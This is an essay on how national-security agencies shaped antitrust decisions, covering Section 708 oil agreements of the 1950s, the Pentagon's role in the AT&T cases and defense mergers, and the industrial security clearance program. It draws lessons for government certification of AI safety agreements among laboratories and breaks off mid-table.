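Iran nationalized the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in the spring of 1951, and Iranian oil soon stopped reaching Western buyers. American companies with wells, refineries and tankers elsewhere could make up much of the loss, but they had to compare their supplies and agree on who would ship what to whom. In June, nineteen of them joined a voluntary agreement on foreign petroleum supply under Section 708, then less than a year old. The Petroleum Administration for Defense, an emergency agency within the Interior Department, sponsored the agreement, and a committee of the companies planned how to replace the Iranian oil.

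Before the 1975 amendments, Section 708 placed far fewer requirements on sponsors than it does now. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *S1537 Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* (1975), the White House file on the bill that replaced the old text, contains that text. Before asking companies to act, a sponsor had to consult the Attorney General and the FTC chairman ten days ahead and get the Attorney General's approval. The President or his delegate also had to find that the companies' actions contributed to national defense. Those actions were then exempt from the antitrust laws, which is stronger protection than today's antitrust defense. Section 708 did not require public notice, open meetings or transcripts, and it set no expiry date for an agreement.

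Anyone could see that Iranian oil had stopped, so the government needed no secret evidence to justify the 1951 agreement. It was harder for outsiders to learn what the companies told one another. The agreement gave the companies legal cover to exchange information about supply, which a cartel also needs to do. At the time, the FTC's staff were finishing a study that described the largest of these companies as close to a cartel. The agreement may still have been right, because Western Europe needed oil quickly and few other companies had enough to sell.

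### The FTC's report on the oil cartel

The FTC voted in December 1949 to investigate agreements among oil companies in foreign trade, and its staff drafted their report from subpoenaed company records in the autumn of 1951. They found that seven international companies, five of them American, controlled most of the oil outside the United States, along with most of its refining, transportation and marketing. The companies did this through layers of jointly owned subsidiaries, which made it easier to observe agreements on price and production. The draft contained no recommendations, according to the FTC's own history of the episode, but it alarmed foreign policy officials.

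In April 1952 Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, wrote to the FTC's chairman, James Mead, that his department should not interfere, but that publishing the commission's report "may seriously impair" American aims in the Middle East. On May 6 the Intelligence Advisory Committee, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies, approved a top secret estimate, the CIA's *Consequences of the Future Revelation of the Contents of Certain Government Documents* (1952). The State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Staff helped prepare it. The minutes by Furnas, a State Department official, record the committee's concern that the FTC report would provide "ammunition for groups in the Middle East operating contrary to U.S. interests".

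That prediction was reasonable, because Iran's government was in a dispute with Anglo-Iranian, one of the seven companies, and would have welcomed an American document describing a cartel. But the committee had set out to estimate the effects of publication abroad, not to determine whether the companies had restrained trade, a question on which the intelligence agencies had no special knowledge. Such an estimate also tends to favor secrecy most when a report is most damning, because opponents can then make the most use of it.

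President Truman asked the Commission on June 5 not to publish. The President could not dismiss members of the FTC, an independent agency, over policy, but Mead agreed within a week. By then the secret had partly leaked. Time described months of leaks, beginning in March with a rumor of a 900-page report too shocking for the public to see, and reporters and members of Congress were demanding the text. Secrecy had probably made the report look worse than its dry contents would have.

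The staff then revised the draft, and Mead (1952) returned to the subject in August in *The Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Mead) to the President*. Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA's director, was still unconvinced. In the CIA's *Report of the Federal Trade Commission on 'International Petroleum Cartel'*, he argued that changes could only reduce the harm, because the problem was the theme of the whole report. He attached a list of deletions and amendments in case the President released the report anyway, and noted that they had come from a representative of the Senate Small Business Committee.

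Truman agreed to the release in a letter he signed on August 16. A handwritten note reproduced in the State Department's *The development of United States policy regarding the applicability of antitrust legislation* shows that an FTC commissioner, Stephen Spingarn, had drafted the letter. Senator John Sparkman, who chaired the Small Business Committee, published the edited report on August 22, so it reached the public through Congress rather than through the FTC, which wrote it. The episode suggests that Congress's right to a copy of any agreement under Section 708 could matter a good deal, at least when a committee chairman is determined and the press already knows what to ask for.

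### The Justice Department's case for prosecution

On June 23, eighteen days after asking the FTC to keep its report secret, Truman had told the Justice Department to put the matter before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring criminal charges. In August the department sent subpoenas to 21 oil companies. The British ambassador asked Acheson whether a formal request from his government to end the investigation would help. According to a memorandum in the Truman Library (1952), Acheson replied that this would be "not only ... harmful but useless". A judge later quashed the subpoena against Anglo-Iranian.

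The real threat to the investigation came from inside the American government. In December the Council asked the State, Defense and Interior departments for a joint paper on what to do about the case, and the Justice Department for a separate one. The Department of Justice's *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel* is the fullest statement of the antitrust side, and it rests largely on national security. Its lawyers argued that the cartel itself was a threat to the country's defense:

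- The American companies made uniform collusive bids when the military bought fuel abroad, and the Pentagon itself had sent the Justice Department the evidence.
- At least three of them had overcharged the Mutual Security Agency, which ran foreign aid, by about $70 million in roughly three years, compared with the prices they charged one another.
- The companies could earn more by investing abroad within the cartel than by drilling at home, where spare production capacity was under a million barrels a day, or 15 percent of consumption.

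The evidence on bids and overcharges is specific and concerns the government's own purchases. The third argument is weaker. The lawyers cited 1948 returns of 27.6 percent on foreign oil investments and 22.7 percent on domestic ones, but cheaper oil in the Middle East could explain the gap without any conspiracy.

They also argued for a criminal case over a civil one. They estimated that an indictment and trial would take twelve to fifteen months, and a civil suit four to six years. A grand jury works in secret, so it would avoid the inflammatory publicity that the diplomats feared. The department had already set up a committee with the State Department, the CIA and the Pentagon to handle sensitive questions, and could send any unsettled ones to the President. The security agencies could thus contribute what they knew without deciding whether the case went forward.

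The department's lawyers wrote of "clear evidence of criminality" but conceded that they knew only the cartel's general structure, and they wanted to continue the inquiry even if indictments were not warranted. This weakened their position, because a diplomat could fairly ask why the country should offend its allies for an inquiry that might end without charges.

### How the criminal investigation ended

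The security departments did not agree among themselves. In late December, Metzger (1952) described their positions to a State Department colleague in *Memorandum by the Assistant Legal Adviser for Economic Affairs*. The department's economic officials, except for the most senior, Harold Linder, wanted to replace the grand jury with a civil suit. A cabinet commission would then have 120 days to say what a settlement should contain for security reasons. Linder leaned toward ending the proceedings without a suit, which one of his subordinates thought would be a whitewash. The Interior Department agreed with Linder.

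The Pentagon also tended to favor dropping the case, even though it had bought fuel at the collusive prices and passed the evidence to prosecutors. In this instance, its interest as a buyer in stopping collusion was not enough to make it want the case to continue. Its preference was not strong, however, and Metzger thought the State Department could persuade it to accept a civil suit.

On January 12, 1953, eight days before he left office, Truman wrote in *Letter to the Attorney General on the Grand Jury Investigation* (1953) that a civil case might best serve national security. He attributed his change of mind to "factors which have emerged" since the investigation began, but did not name them. Readers of the published letter learned that security was the reason, but not what the danger was or which departments had asked for the change.

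This letter offered to end the grand jury investigation if the companies agreed to hand over the documents the jury had demanded, though the FTC's history treats it as an order to pursue civil litigation. According to *World Oil* (1953), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, the companies rejected the offer and asked the court to quash the investigation, but the judge refused. They presumably expected better terms from the next administration, and they got them. In April 1953, under President Eisenhower, the government abandoned the criminal proceedings and filed a civil suit against the five American companies, Standard Oil of New Jersey, Socony-Vacuum, Standard Oil of California, Texaco and Gulf. According to a Council minute published by the State Department, the new Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned that even this suit would seriously harm foreign relations unless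 the lawyers took due account of them.

The companies and their executives no longer risked conviction. The suit lasted about fifteen years, until 1968, and ended without a trial after several defendants settled and the government gradually narrowed its claims. Kaufman concludes in *Oil cartel case*, a documentary history, that ideas of national interest and national security largely destroyed the suit's value. The length of the case supports this conclusion, although large antitrust suits often run long for other reasons.

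### Clearing the Iranian consortium

As that suit began, the government came to need the same companies. In August 1953, American and British intelligence helped organize a coup that removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the nationalization. Iran's new government was willing to sell oil again, but Anglo-Iranian was too unpopular to return alone, so the American and British governments favored having a consortium of the major companies run the Iranian fields. Earlier in August, the Council had let the State Department's negotiators treat antitrust enforcement against Western oil companies in the Middle East as secondary to national security.

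The five defendants in the civil suit were the obvious American members, and their lawyers worried about planning a joint venture with foreign rivals. In December the State Department told Standard Oil of New Jersey that it did not object to the companies attending talks in London. Phleger recorded in *AIOC Invites U.S. Firms to London* that the condition was the presence of Herbert Hoover Jr., an oil consultant to the Secretary of State. The only supervision came from a consultant to the department that wanted the deal, which would not satisfy Section 708 today.

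The Council then asked Attorney General Herbert Brownell for his view of the plan. In January 1954 he advised that taking part in the consortium would not in itself violate the antitrust laws. That did not fully settle the matter, since the State Department's list of documents includes an April letter to him from the Under Secretary of State and another Council discussion in August. Iran and the companies completed their agreement that autumn.

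Brownell's opinion did not come under Section 708, so it gave the companies no statutory defense, and a private plaintiff could still have sued. It helped them in practice because his own department, the most likely plaintiff, would find it very hard to attack an arrangement he had approved. The opinion also weakened the suit he was already pursuing, because the Justice Department was now accusing five companies of controlling foreign oil jointly with their rivals while permitting them to do so in Iran. The department's lawyers had objected to the cartel's agreements a year earlier, calling them "private treaties" and writing that the government itself should make decisions affecting national security.

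The public knew that the companies were negotiating and, by the autumn, which ones had joined the consortium. It did not know how the Council had weighed antitrust law, and a Senate committee published its volume of documents on the consortium and national security only in 1974. The five American companies together first took 40 percent of the consortium and then gave up a small part of it to a group of smaller American firms. The members also agreed privately on a formula for setting Iran's total output each year, and the formula became public only during a Senate investigation in 1974. This agreement among rivals to limit output is the part of the arrangement most like a pause agreement, and outsiders had the least chance to examine it.

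Officials had serious reasons for wanting the consortium. Iran shared a long border with the Soviet Union, had an active communist party, and had lost most of its oil income for three years. Officials feared that if its economy failed, Soviet influence would follow. They chose the large companies partly for a commercial reason. Other countries had raised production to replace Iranian oil, and only companies with fields elsewhere could make room for its return by holding back production there. This is a good argument for the consortium, but it depends on the companies' power to regulate world output, which the Justice Department was suing them over. The later admission of smaller firms suggests that the government could have insisted on somewhat more competition without losing the deal.

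### The Suez committee, 1956 and 1957

The government used Section 708 again after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, the route for much of Western Europe's oil, in July 1956. In August the government approved a plan of action under the existing petroleum agreement, and fifteen American companies formed the Middle East Emergency Committee to plan how to reroute tankers and send more American oil to Europe if the canal closed. It closed in early November, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt.

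The committee did not begin its emergency work until November 30. Eisenhower held it back to press Britain and France, which needed the oil, to withdraw. He had good reasons for opposing the invasion, but for several weeks a dispute unrelated to competition or supply kept the companies from using a legally approved plan to relieve a shortage. A certifier with wider responsibilities can withhold approval for unrelated purposes as easily as it can grant it.

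Once the committee started work, the plan did what the government had intended, and Europe got through the winter without a severe shortage. The canal reopened in April 1957. The companies gained protection for joint planning of shipments at a time when their oil was in great demand. The public could see more of this than in the Iranian case, because newspapers covered the crisis and the government had announced the committee. When American crude prices rose in January 1957, senators held hearings. In 1958 a grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for fixing the increase, though a judge acquitted them in 1960. Approval to coordinate shipments had not stopped the Justice Department from prosecuting conduct it thought was outside the agreement.

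### How Congress rewrote Section 708 in 1975

Congress was uneasy about voluntary agreements long before it rewrote the law. According to the Senate Banking Committee's 1975 report, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file, Senator William Fulbright objected forcefully in 1954 to the lack of safeguards, and Congress later banned new agreements until 1969. The report lists 1956–57, 1967 and 1974 as the years when oil disruptions required such agreements. The government could act in 1967 despite the ban, presumably because the petroleum agreement was already in force.

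The committee called the old Section 708 "open-ended" and found that it had no mechanism for reviewing whether an agreement was still necessary. In the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975*, Congress replaced the section with the main features of the present procedure.

| Subject | Before 1975 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A wish to further the Act's objectives | A finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense |
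| Test for approval | Contribution to national defense, with the Attorney General's consent to each request | Sponsor certifies need; Attorney General finds that nothing less anticompetitive would do |
| Meetings to develop an agreement | No rules | Notice, antitrust officials present, full transcript |
| Duration | No limit | Two years, renewable |
| Protection | Approved acts fall outside antitrust law | A defense that requires good faith and full compliance |
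| Challenge to secrecy | No provision | Suit in federal court in Washington |

The agencies that sponsored agreements disliked the change. The Pentagon's lawyers objected that waiting for a direct threat would prevent orderly planning, and that the procedures would make agreements less effective. The State Department found the procedures unnecessarily burdensome. More surprisingly, the Justice Department had testified against the bill. It wrote that the amendments mostly put into law the safeguards it already used, and it did not want to have to attend nearly every meeting. Of the agencies that wrote to the White House, only the FTC supported the safeguards, but none of the others asked President Ford to veto the bill.

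The Justice Department's account may have been accurate for the agreements it reviewed. But safeguards that depend on the Attorney General's discretion protect competition only as long as he is willing and able to insist on them, and the Council's handling of the Iranian consortium had shown how weak that protection could be when a President wanted a deal. The House committee considered statutory antitrust immunity extraordinary. It worried that companies would use approved meetings to reach agreements beyond what officials had authorized, and it expected the minutes to help honest companies prove their good faith.

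How much the oil experience caused the rewrite is less certain. Oil clearly influenced the bill through the International Energy Program, a November 1974 agreement under which consuming countries would share oil in an emergency. American companies needed antitrust protection to take part, and the Senate committee modeled many of the new safeguards on those the Justice Department and the FTC had devised for these companies. The committee also worried that governments could amend the program without asking Congress while the companies kept their protection. Oil was the main use of the law at the time, since most of the agreements between munitions makers had been inactive for years.

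The link to the 1950s is much weaker. *Multinational oil corporations and U.S. foreign policy*, a report by the Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, appeared on January 2, 1975, less than four months before senators introduced the bill, and the senators who wrote the bill may well have known of it. But the Senate and House committees did not mention that report, the cartel investigation or the Iranian consortium when they explained why the law needed changing. Fulbright made his objection in the year the consortium was formed, but the Senate committee did not connect the two.

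Congress also wrote a separate Section 708A for the energy program, which allowed more secrecy. Officials could close meetings on foreign policy grounds, for example. Ford signed the bill on December 16, 1975, and these rules were due to take effect 120 days later, in mid-April. On December 22, another energy law set its own terms for the program. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Standby Energy Authorities*, that law removed the program from Sections 708 and 708A after 90 days. That period ended in March, about three weeks before the special rules for oil companies would have taken effect.

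## The Pentagon as a judge of competition in the AT&T case and the defense mergers

In the oil dispute of 1952, the Pentagon had only a mild preference for dropping the case. It cared far more about the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), and it tried in 1953 and again in 1981 to stop the Justice Department from breaking the company up. The first attempt helped keep AT&T whole for a generation, but the second failed after a judge examined how defense officials had reached their opinion. The Pentagon has also long judged mergers among its own suppliers. It encouraged these mergers in the 1990s and came to regret it.

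### The 1949 suit and the Defense Department's letter

AT&T ran most of the country's telephone service through its long-distance network and local companies, known together as the Bell System. It also owned Western Electric, which made the equipment those companies bought. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, the department asked the court to make AT&T sell Western Electric, split it into three companies, and require AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bids. California's utility regulator had just found that Western Electric charged 45 percent less than the average independent manufacturer, which weakened the case. But Western Electric produced on a far larger scale than the independents, so its prices could be lower than theirs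 and still higher than they would have been under competition.

Stanley Barnes, who took over the Antitrust Division under President Eisenhower, inherited 144 cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. At private meetings in April and July 1953, Justice Department officials suggested to AT&T that they would let it keep Western Electric if it offered enough in return for the department to save face. Herbert Brownell, the Attorney General who cleared the Iranian oil consortium a few months later, also met with the company at a resort hotel outside Washington. Thomas Kauper, who ran the Antitrust Division two decades later, calls these circumstances "somewhat peculiar" in *The AT&T Case* (2009).

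Meanwhile AT&T was gathering support at the Pentagon, which relied heavily on it as a contractor. The company built missiles, managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, and was about to work on SAGE, a computer network for air defense. In July 1953 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from AT&T would endanger this work, and defense officials lobbied Barnes to dismiss the case. Their argument had merit, because Western Electric's factories and AT&T's Bell Laboratories worked closely together on weapons, and dividing the manufacturer into three could well have delayed that work.

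The House antitrust subcommittee opened hearings on the settlement in March 1958 and published a scathing report in January 1959. It found that AT&T had drafted the Defense Department's letter. Brownell had therefore received the defendant's argument, signed by a cabinet secretary, instead of the independent assessment he could have expected. Wilson may have agreed with what he signed, since the department held the same view for decades afterwards. But all Brownell learned from the letter that he could not have learned from AT&T's own lawyers was that the Pentagon was willing to support them.

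### The decree of 1956

On January 24, 1956, the two sides announced a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its order without deciding who was right. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable royalty and stay out of every business except regulated communications and government work. Time reported that Barnes called the decree a "major compromise". According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), nobody had testified in the suit and the court had decided no issue of fact or law. The Pentagon's claim about weapons work was therefore never tested by cross-examination.

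The Pentagon was not solely responsible for this outcome. The Justice Department had hinted at a retreat early in the talks, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the civilian agency that regulated AT&T, was evidently as uncritical of the company as the Pentagon was. The FCC told the department that it did not need to separate Western Electric from AT&T, according to an article on the history site Bunk. The commissioners deleted two paragraphs that an FCC lawyer had drafted for that reply. In them, the lawyer admitted that the agency did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, and that its powers depended on resources it might not have.

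Kauper thinks the decree was "profoundly anticompetitive", mainly because it kept AT&T out of the computer business. The decree's patent terms helped other companies, though AT&T already licensed its inventions fairly freely. The House hearings also damaged the Antitrust Division's reputation, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. This damage was part of the background to a second suit.

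### The study of 1981

The Department of Justice (1974) announced that suit on November 20, 1974. Under Kauper, the Antitrust Division accused AT&T of refusing to connect rival long-distance companies such as MCI to its local networks, and of obstructing customers who wanted to attach other makers' equipment. FCC commissioners and staff had told the division that AT&T was "unregulatable". The division asked the court to separate Western Electric, the local companies and the long-distance business from one another.

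By 1981 the case was at trial before Judge Harold Greene in Washington. The Defense Department produced a study that predicted substantial harm to national security if the court separated local from long-distance service. According to the study, the military needed the Bell System to remain a regulated monopoly that planned and managed the whole national network, and the Justice Department did not understand how that network worked in an emergency. On August 3 AT&T's lawyers tried to use the study as evidence, and on August 13 Greene held a hearing on where it had come from.

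His ruling a week later, *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1981), describes how the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the department's communications, prepared the study. The agency's lawyers turned at once to AT&T, the government's opponent in the suit. AT&T employees attended at least three meetings, handed over a box of materials, and gave opinions on what various forms of breakup would do. The agency sought out no telecommunications company that favored a breakup, and AT&T was the only private company it allowed to comment on the draft. It sent AT&T one of the 44 copies of the finished study about a week before the Justice Department received its own, and then told AT&T's lawyers that they could use the study in court.

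The agency could not check what AT&T had told it. Its general counsel testified that "we had no information on the Bell System network planning" before AT&T's briefings. The only person who claimed to have the expertise to verify the technical data was also a lawyer. More senior defense officials passed the study on to the President without substantially checking it themselves.

Greene still admitted the study as evidence, because the department had held its opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. He gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study, but noted that its technical information was not necessarily wrong. He found nothing improper in AT&T's conduct, but wrote that the acts of the agency's staff, taken together, were "not within the bounds of propriety". The study also claimed that a breakup would not serve the economic interests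 of telephone users, and Greene wondered in a footnote on what basis the Defense Department spoke for those interests.

The House subcommittee published its findings on Wilson's letter more than five years after he sent it, when the decree had been in force for three years. Greene established where the 1981 study came from in seventeen days. The drafting was equally one-sided both times, but in 1981 the department's opinion had to go through a trial, where a judge could question the people who wrote it.

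The study did not stop the case. William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, had vowed to "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases*. His two superiors had withdrawn because of conflicts of interest, so he reported directly to the White House. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* says AT&T gave in in December 1981 mainly because Congress was considering a law that could have been worse for it than Baxter's terms. The two sides signed a settlement on January 8, 1982, and Greene approved it in August after ten changes. In 1984, the local companies became seven independent regional ones, while AT&T kept long distance, Bell Laboratories and Western Electric.

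The breakup left intact the link between AT&T and Western Electric, which Wilson had defended, but cut the link between local and long-distance service, which the 1981 study had defended. The department did need a network that would work in a war. The final decree addressed that need with a narrower measure, requiring the regional companies to keep a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. It is hard to judge whether the military lost anything further, but the negotiators found an option between the monopoly and the serious harm that the study had presented as the only choices.

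The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same argument about AI companies, warning that breakups or orders to share data could unintentionally disrupt systems that national security depends on. But its warning concerns only the choice of remedy, whereas the 1981 study called for an end to attempts to restructure the telephone industry.

### From 51 prime contractors to 5

When defense budgets fell after the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge. At a 1993 dinner, since nicknamed the Last Supper, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives that the department could no longer afford to keep all of them in business. The department also let merged companies charge some of their restructuring costs to defense contracts. It reasoned that fewer companies with fuller factories would cost the government less.

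Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counts 51 prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the government, in aerospace and defense in 1993 and 5 in 2000. The survivors were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The report also counts American suppliers of particular weapons:

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
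|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In missiles and aircraft, the whole decline had happened by 1998. The department concluded in 2022 that the mergers of the 1990s had "significantly reduced competition for weapons programs" and that further consolidation could have serious consequences for national security. It noted that only two American companies still made solid rocket motors and that one prime contractor remained in hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. It also noted that Northrop Grumman had won a contract to develop the next land-based nuclear missile without competition after Boeing withdrew, complaining that the contest was unfair.

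The report is more cautious about prices and acknowledges that studies "have not found a strong correlation" between consolidation and the cost of weapons programs. Its figures on competition also depend heavily on the measure. Companies compete for more than 90 percent of the department's contracts by number, 50 to 60 percent by value, and only 15 to 40 percent by value for major weapons and equipment. The last figure is the most relevant to the mergers, because the first includes many small purchases such as food and cleaning.

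The report lists shrinking budgets, low interest rates and long waits between new programs among the main reasons for consolidation, but not the Pentagon's own encouragement. Some mergers would certainly have happened without it, since the department could not have kept 51 prime contractors busy on a smaller budget. The antitrust agencies also reviewed the large mergers and let most of them through, sometimes with conditions. The Pentagon changed its mind fairly quickly, and in 1998 it supported the Justice Department's suit against Lockheed Martin's planned purchase of Northrop Grumman, which the companies then abandoned. So the Pentagon, as a buyer, saw the savings from mergers more clearly than the later costs, and it learned from experience after most of the mergers were complete.

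### Who decides on a defense merger

In 1994, while the Pentagon was encouraging defense contractors to merge, a task force of its outside advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, wrote that "the antitrust agencies should continue to determine the ultimate question" of whether to challenge a merger.

In 2015 Lockheed Martin was buying the helicopter maker Sikorsky for $9 billion, and the Justice Department had cleared the deal without an extended investigation. The Pentagon supported the purchase but immediately warned that it would not welcome mergers between the largest contractors, according to the law firm Jones Day's alert *US DOJ and FTC Promise Pentagon Aggressive Antitrust Enforcement in Defense Mergers* (2016). By then the Pentagon was worried that antitrust law was too weak to stop mergers. It sought its own statutory power over defense mergers, separate from that of the antitrust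 agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *FTC and DOJ Question DoD's Proposed National Security Trump Card* (2016) describes.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission answered in April 2016 with a joint statement, *Preserving Competition in the Defense Industry* (2016). Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies argued that this test already covered the Pentagon's concerns, including innovation, skilled workers and the capacity to raise production in a war. They said they would rely on the Pentagon's expertise, "often as the only purchaser", and give its views "substantial weight" on subjects such as national security, but would still decide themselves whether to sue. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Joint Statement on Preserving Competition*, Bill Baer, then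 head of the Antitrust Division, attributed the timing to speculation about further mergers, but Jones Day's lawyers pointed to the Pentagon's threat to seek legislation. A Pentagon spokesperson soon said that the department had ended that effort, according to GovCon Wire's *Weekly Roundup April 11* (2016).

The Pentagon asks the military offices that buy from the merging companies how the deal would affect them. Its staff attend briefings with the antitrust agencies, question the companies, and send the agencies a recommendation. The agencies usually keep their review open until they receive it, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Increasing M&A Oversight With Affirmative HSR Filing Obligation*. They can sue to block a merger even if the Pentagon approves it, and if the Pentagon objects, they still need evidence that will persuade a judge. A defense sponsor has more power under Section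 708 of the Defense Production Act, because no agreement can go ahead without the sponsor's approval.

### TransDigm and Stellant

TransDigm's attempt to buy Stellant Systems, which collapsed in July 2026, shows how the arrangement works when antitrust officials are reluctant. TransDigm, an aerospace supplier that Pentagon officials had accused of overcharging, agreed in December 2025 to buy Stellant for $960 million. The two companies compete to supply and repair radar components for the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Air Force's F-16 fighters.

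*Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, 2026) reported on July 8 that the Antitrust Division's staff had prepared a lawsuit, but Justice Department leaders had not approved it and were discussing a settlement. The decision rested largely with Stanley Woodward, who later told AI companies that existing law could accommodate their safety work. According to the reporters' anonymous sources, he had already rejected at least two other merger challenges. The sources also said the Pentagon had serious concerns about depending on a single supplier and paying much higher prices.

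Five days later, TransDigm abandoned the purchase after the Justice Department told the companies it would sue. In the department's press release, *TransDigm Abandons Proposed Acquisition of Stellant Systems* (2026), Woodward thanked the Pentagon, calling it "crucial to this investigation". Press releases about joint work usually include such thanks, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon changed his mind. But the Pentagon favored competition in this case, and it knew better than anyone which radar parts it could buy elsewhere. The antitrust staff agreed with it, so the case does not show what happens when the two disagree.

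### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The antitrust agencies still decide whether to challenge a merger, but the Pentagon now learns of more mergers, and sooner. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the FTC before they complete it. Chiow (2026) notes in *New Guidance For Defense-Sector M&A Review* that since 2025 the notification form has required them to report certain defense and intelligence contracts. In guidance published on February 2, 2026, the Pentagon also told companies to notify it directly at the same time if the deal may affect defense suppliers. The guidance implements Section 857 of a defense law that Congress passed in 2023.

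The change responded to a gap in the Pentagon's merger reviews. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Pentagon assessed about 40 mergers a year on average, although it had counted about 400 defense deals in 2017 alone. The new criteria are broad. According to Mondaq's *M&A Deals Requiring HSR Filings May Also Require Notice* (2026), a deal may qualify if either company has held a defense contract or intends to seek one, or if it involves one of six critical technologies, the first listed being applied artificial intelligence. A merger between frontier laboratories would almost certainly qualify. The guidance does not specify how long the Pentagon may take or whether it has enough staff for the extra work.

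The Pentagon's influence may be harder for outsiders to see than antitrust enforcement, which usually leaves public complaints, settlements and court opinions. A defense assessment may be classified or commercially sensitive. National Law Review's *Beyond Antitrust* gives the example of IonQ, a quantum computing company that bought the chip manufacturer SkyWater. The FTC ended its review early. Its commissioners referred repeatedly to national security in their statements but did not say whether the Pentagon had taken part, so readers cannot tell whether that judgment came from defense experts or the commissioners themselves.

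The Pentagon is also becoming an investor in the companies whose mergers it assesses. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* describes how Lockheed Martin dropped its attempt to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of solid rocket motors, in 2022 after the FTC sued. L3Harris bought Aerojet the following year, and the Pentagon now has an investment in L3Harris's rocket motor business. If L3Harris proposed to buy a rival, the antitrust agencies would have to discount the Pentagon's advice, because the Pentagon would be both a customer and an investor that stood to profit from the deal.

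### What the Pentagon knew, and what it stood to lose

Defenders of a larger role for the Pentagon are right that it understood needs antitrust lawyers could not assess. Baxter's staff did not know which telephone lines the military would require in a nuclear crisis, and no lawyer at the FTC knows whether the Navy can use another company's radar part. The Pentagon's knowledge is most reliable on what it needs and which products will meet those needs. In 1981 it went further and judged how the telephone industry worked and what would happen if a court reorganized it. For that it depended on AT&T, which had the most to lose, and it lacked the people to check what the company said. A security agency certifying an AI safety agreement would run the same risk if its evidence of danger came mainly from the laboratories asking for approval.

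The Pentagon's defenders can also say that it suffers when competition disappears, which gives it a strong reason to judge carefully. The TransDigm case supports them. But this incentive did not prevent the mistake of 1993, when the savings were immediate and the loss of competition lay years ahead. The incentive is also weaker when the Pentagon makes up less of the market. It buys nearly all the missiles, so it pays for a bad missile merger itself, but it bought only a small part of the country's telephone service, so ordinary subscribers paid most of any overcharge by Western Electric. In microelectronics, the Pentagon is about 1 percent of the customer base, by its own 2022 estimate. The market for AI models looks more like the telephone market, since the Pentagon is one customer among a great many businesses and individuals. If it approved an agreement that kept a useful model off the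 market for longer than safety required, most of the harm would fall on other people.

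## Secret industrial programs and the A-12 aircraft lawsuit

AT&T offered the Pentagon's 1981 study as evidence in open court, so Judge Greene could ask who had written it and how much they knew. Judges often cannot ask such questions about classified work. In 1991 the government canceled the A-12, a secret Navy aircraft, and the contractors sued. Twenty years later the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could win, because a full trial would have revealed military secrets. Laboratories that signed a classified safety agreement could face the same problem in court. Long before any lawsuit, secrecy would also limit who inside each company could know why it was holding back a model.

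### How a company gets access to secrets

Companies that handle government secrets work under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created in 1993. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), runs most of it. The program covers classified information that companies hold while working on "contracts, programs, bids or research and development efforts", according to DCSA (2026).

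A company first needs a facility clearance, an official decision that the government can trust it with secrets up to a certain level. Despite the name, the decision covers the company's owners and managers as well as its building. A company cannot apply on its own, so a federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the work requires access. A security agency that certified safety agreements could therefore influence which laboratories saw the evidence by choosing whom to sponsor.

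The DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to K4I's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, a summary of an April 2026 audit. GAO reported that in fiscal 2025 the DCSA, with just over 470 people for this work, carried out over 4,600 security reviews, a little more than one for every three facilities, and documented 815 violations. These staff check whether companies protect secrets. They have no experience of checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement with one another, so a certifier would need other staff to monitor a pause.

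Officials could probably clear laboratory staff even though a safety agreement is not a contract to supply the government. The program's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) have a section on a similar arrangement, a Homeland Security program that clears employees of companies running critical infrastructure, such as power grids, even if those companies have no classified contracts.

Everyone who will read the material also needs a personal clearance, which takes months. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting and news site for people with clearances, reports that a Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee now takes 243 days on average. The investigation takes 97 of those days, and officials then take another 126 to decide. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) had given lower figures, but only for the fastest 90 percent of cases, so the increase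 does not show that the process has slowed by that much. The government's reports on vetting reform, PAC's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* and PAC's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, use the older measure.

| Days to process an initial clearance | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
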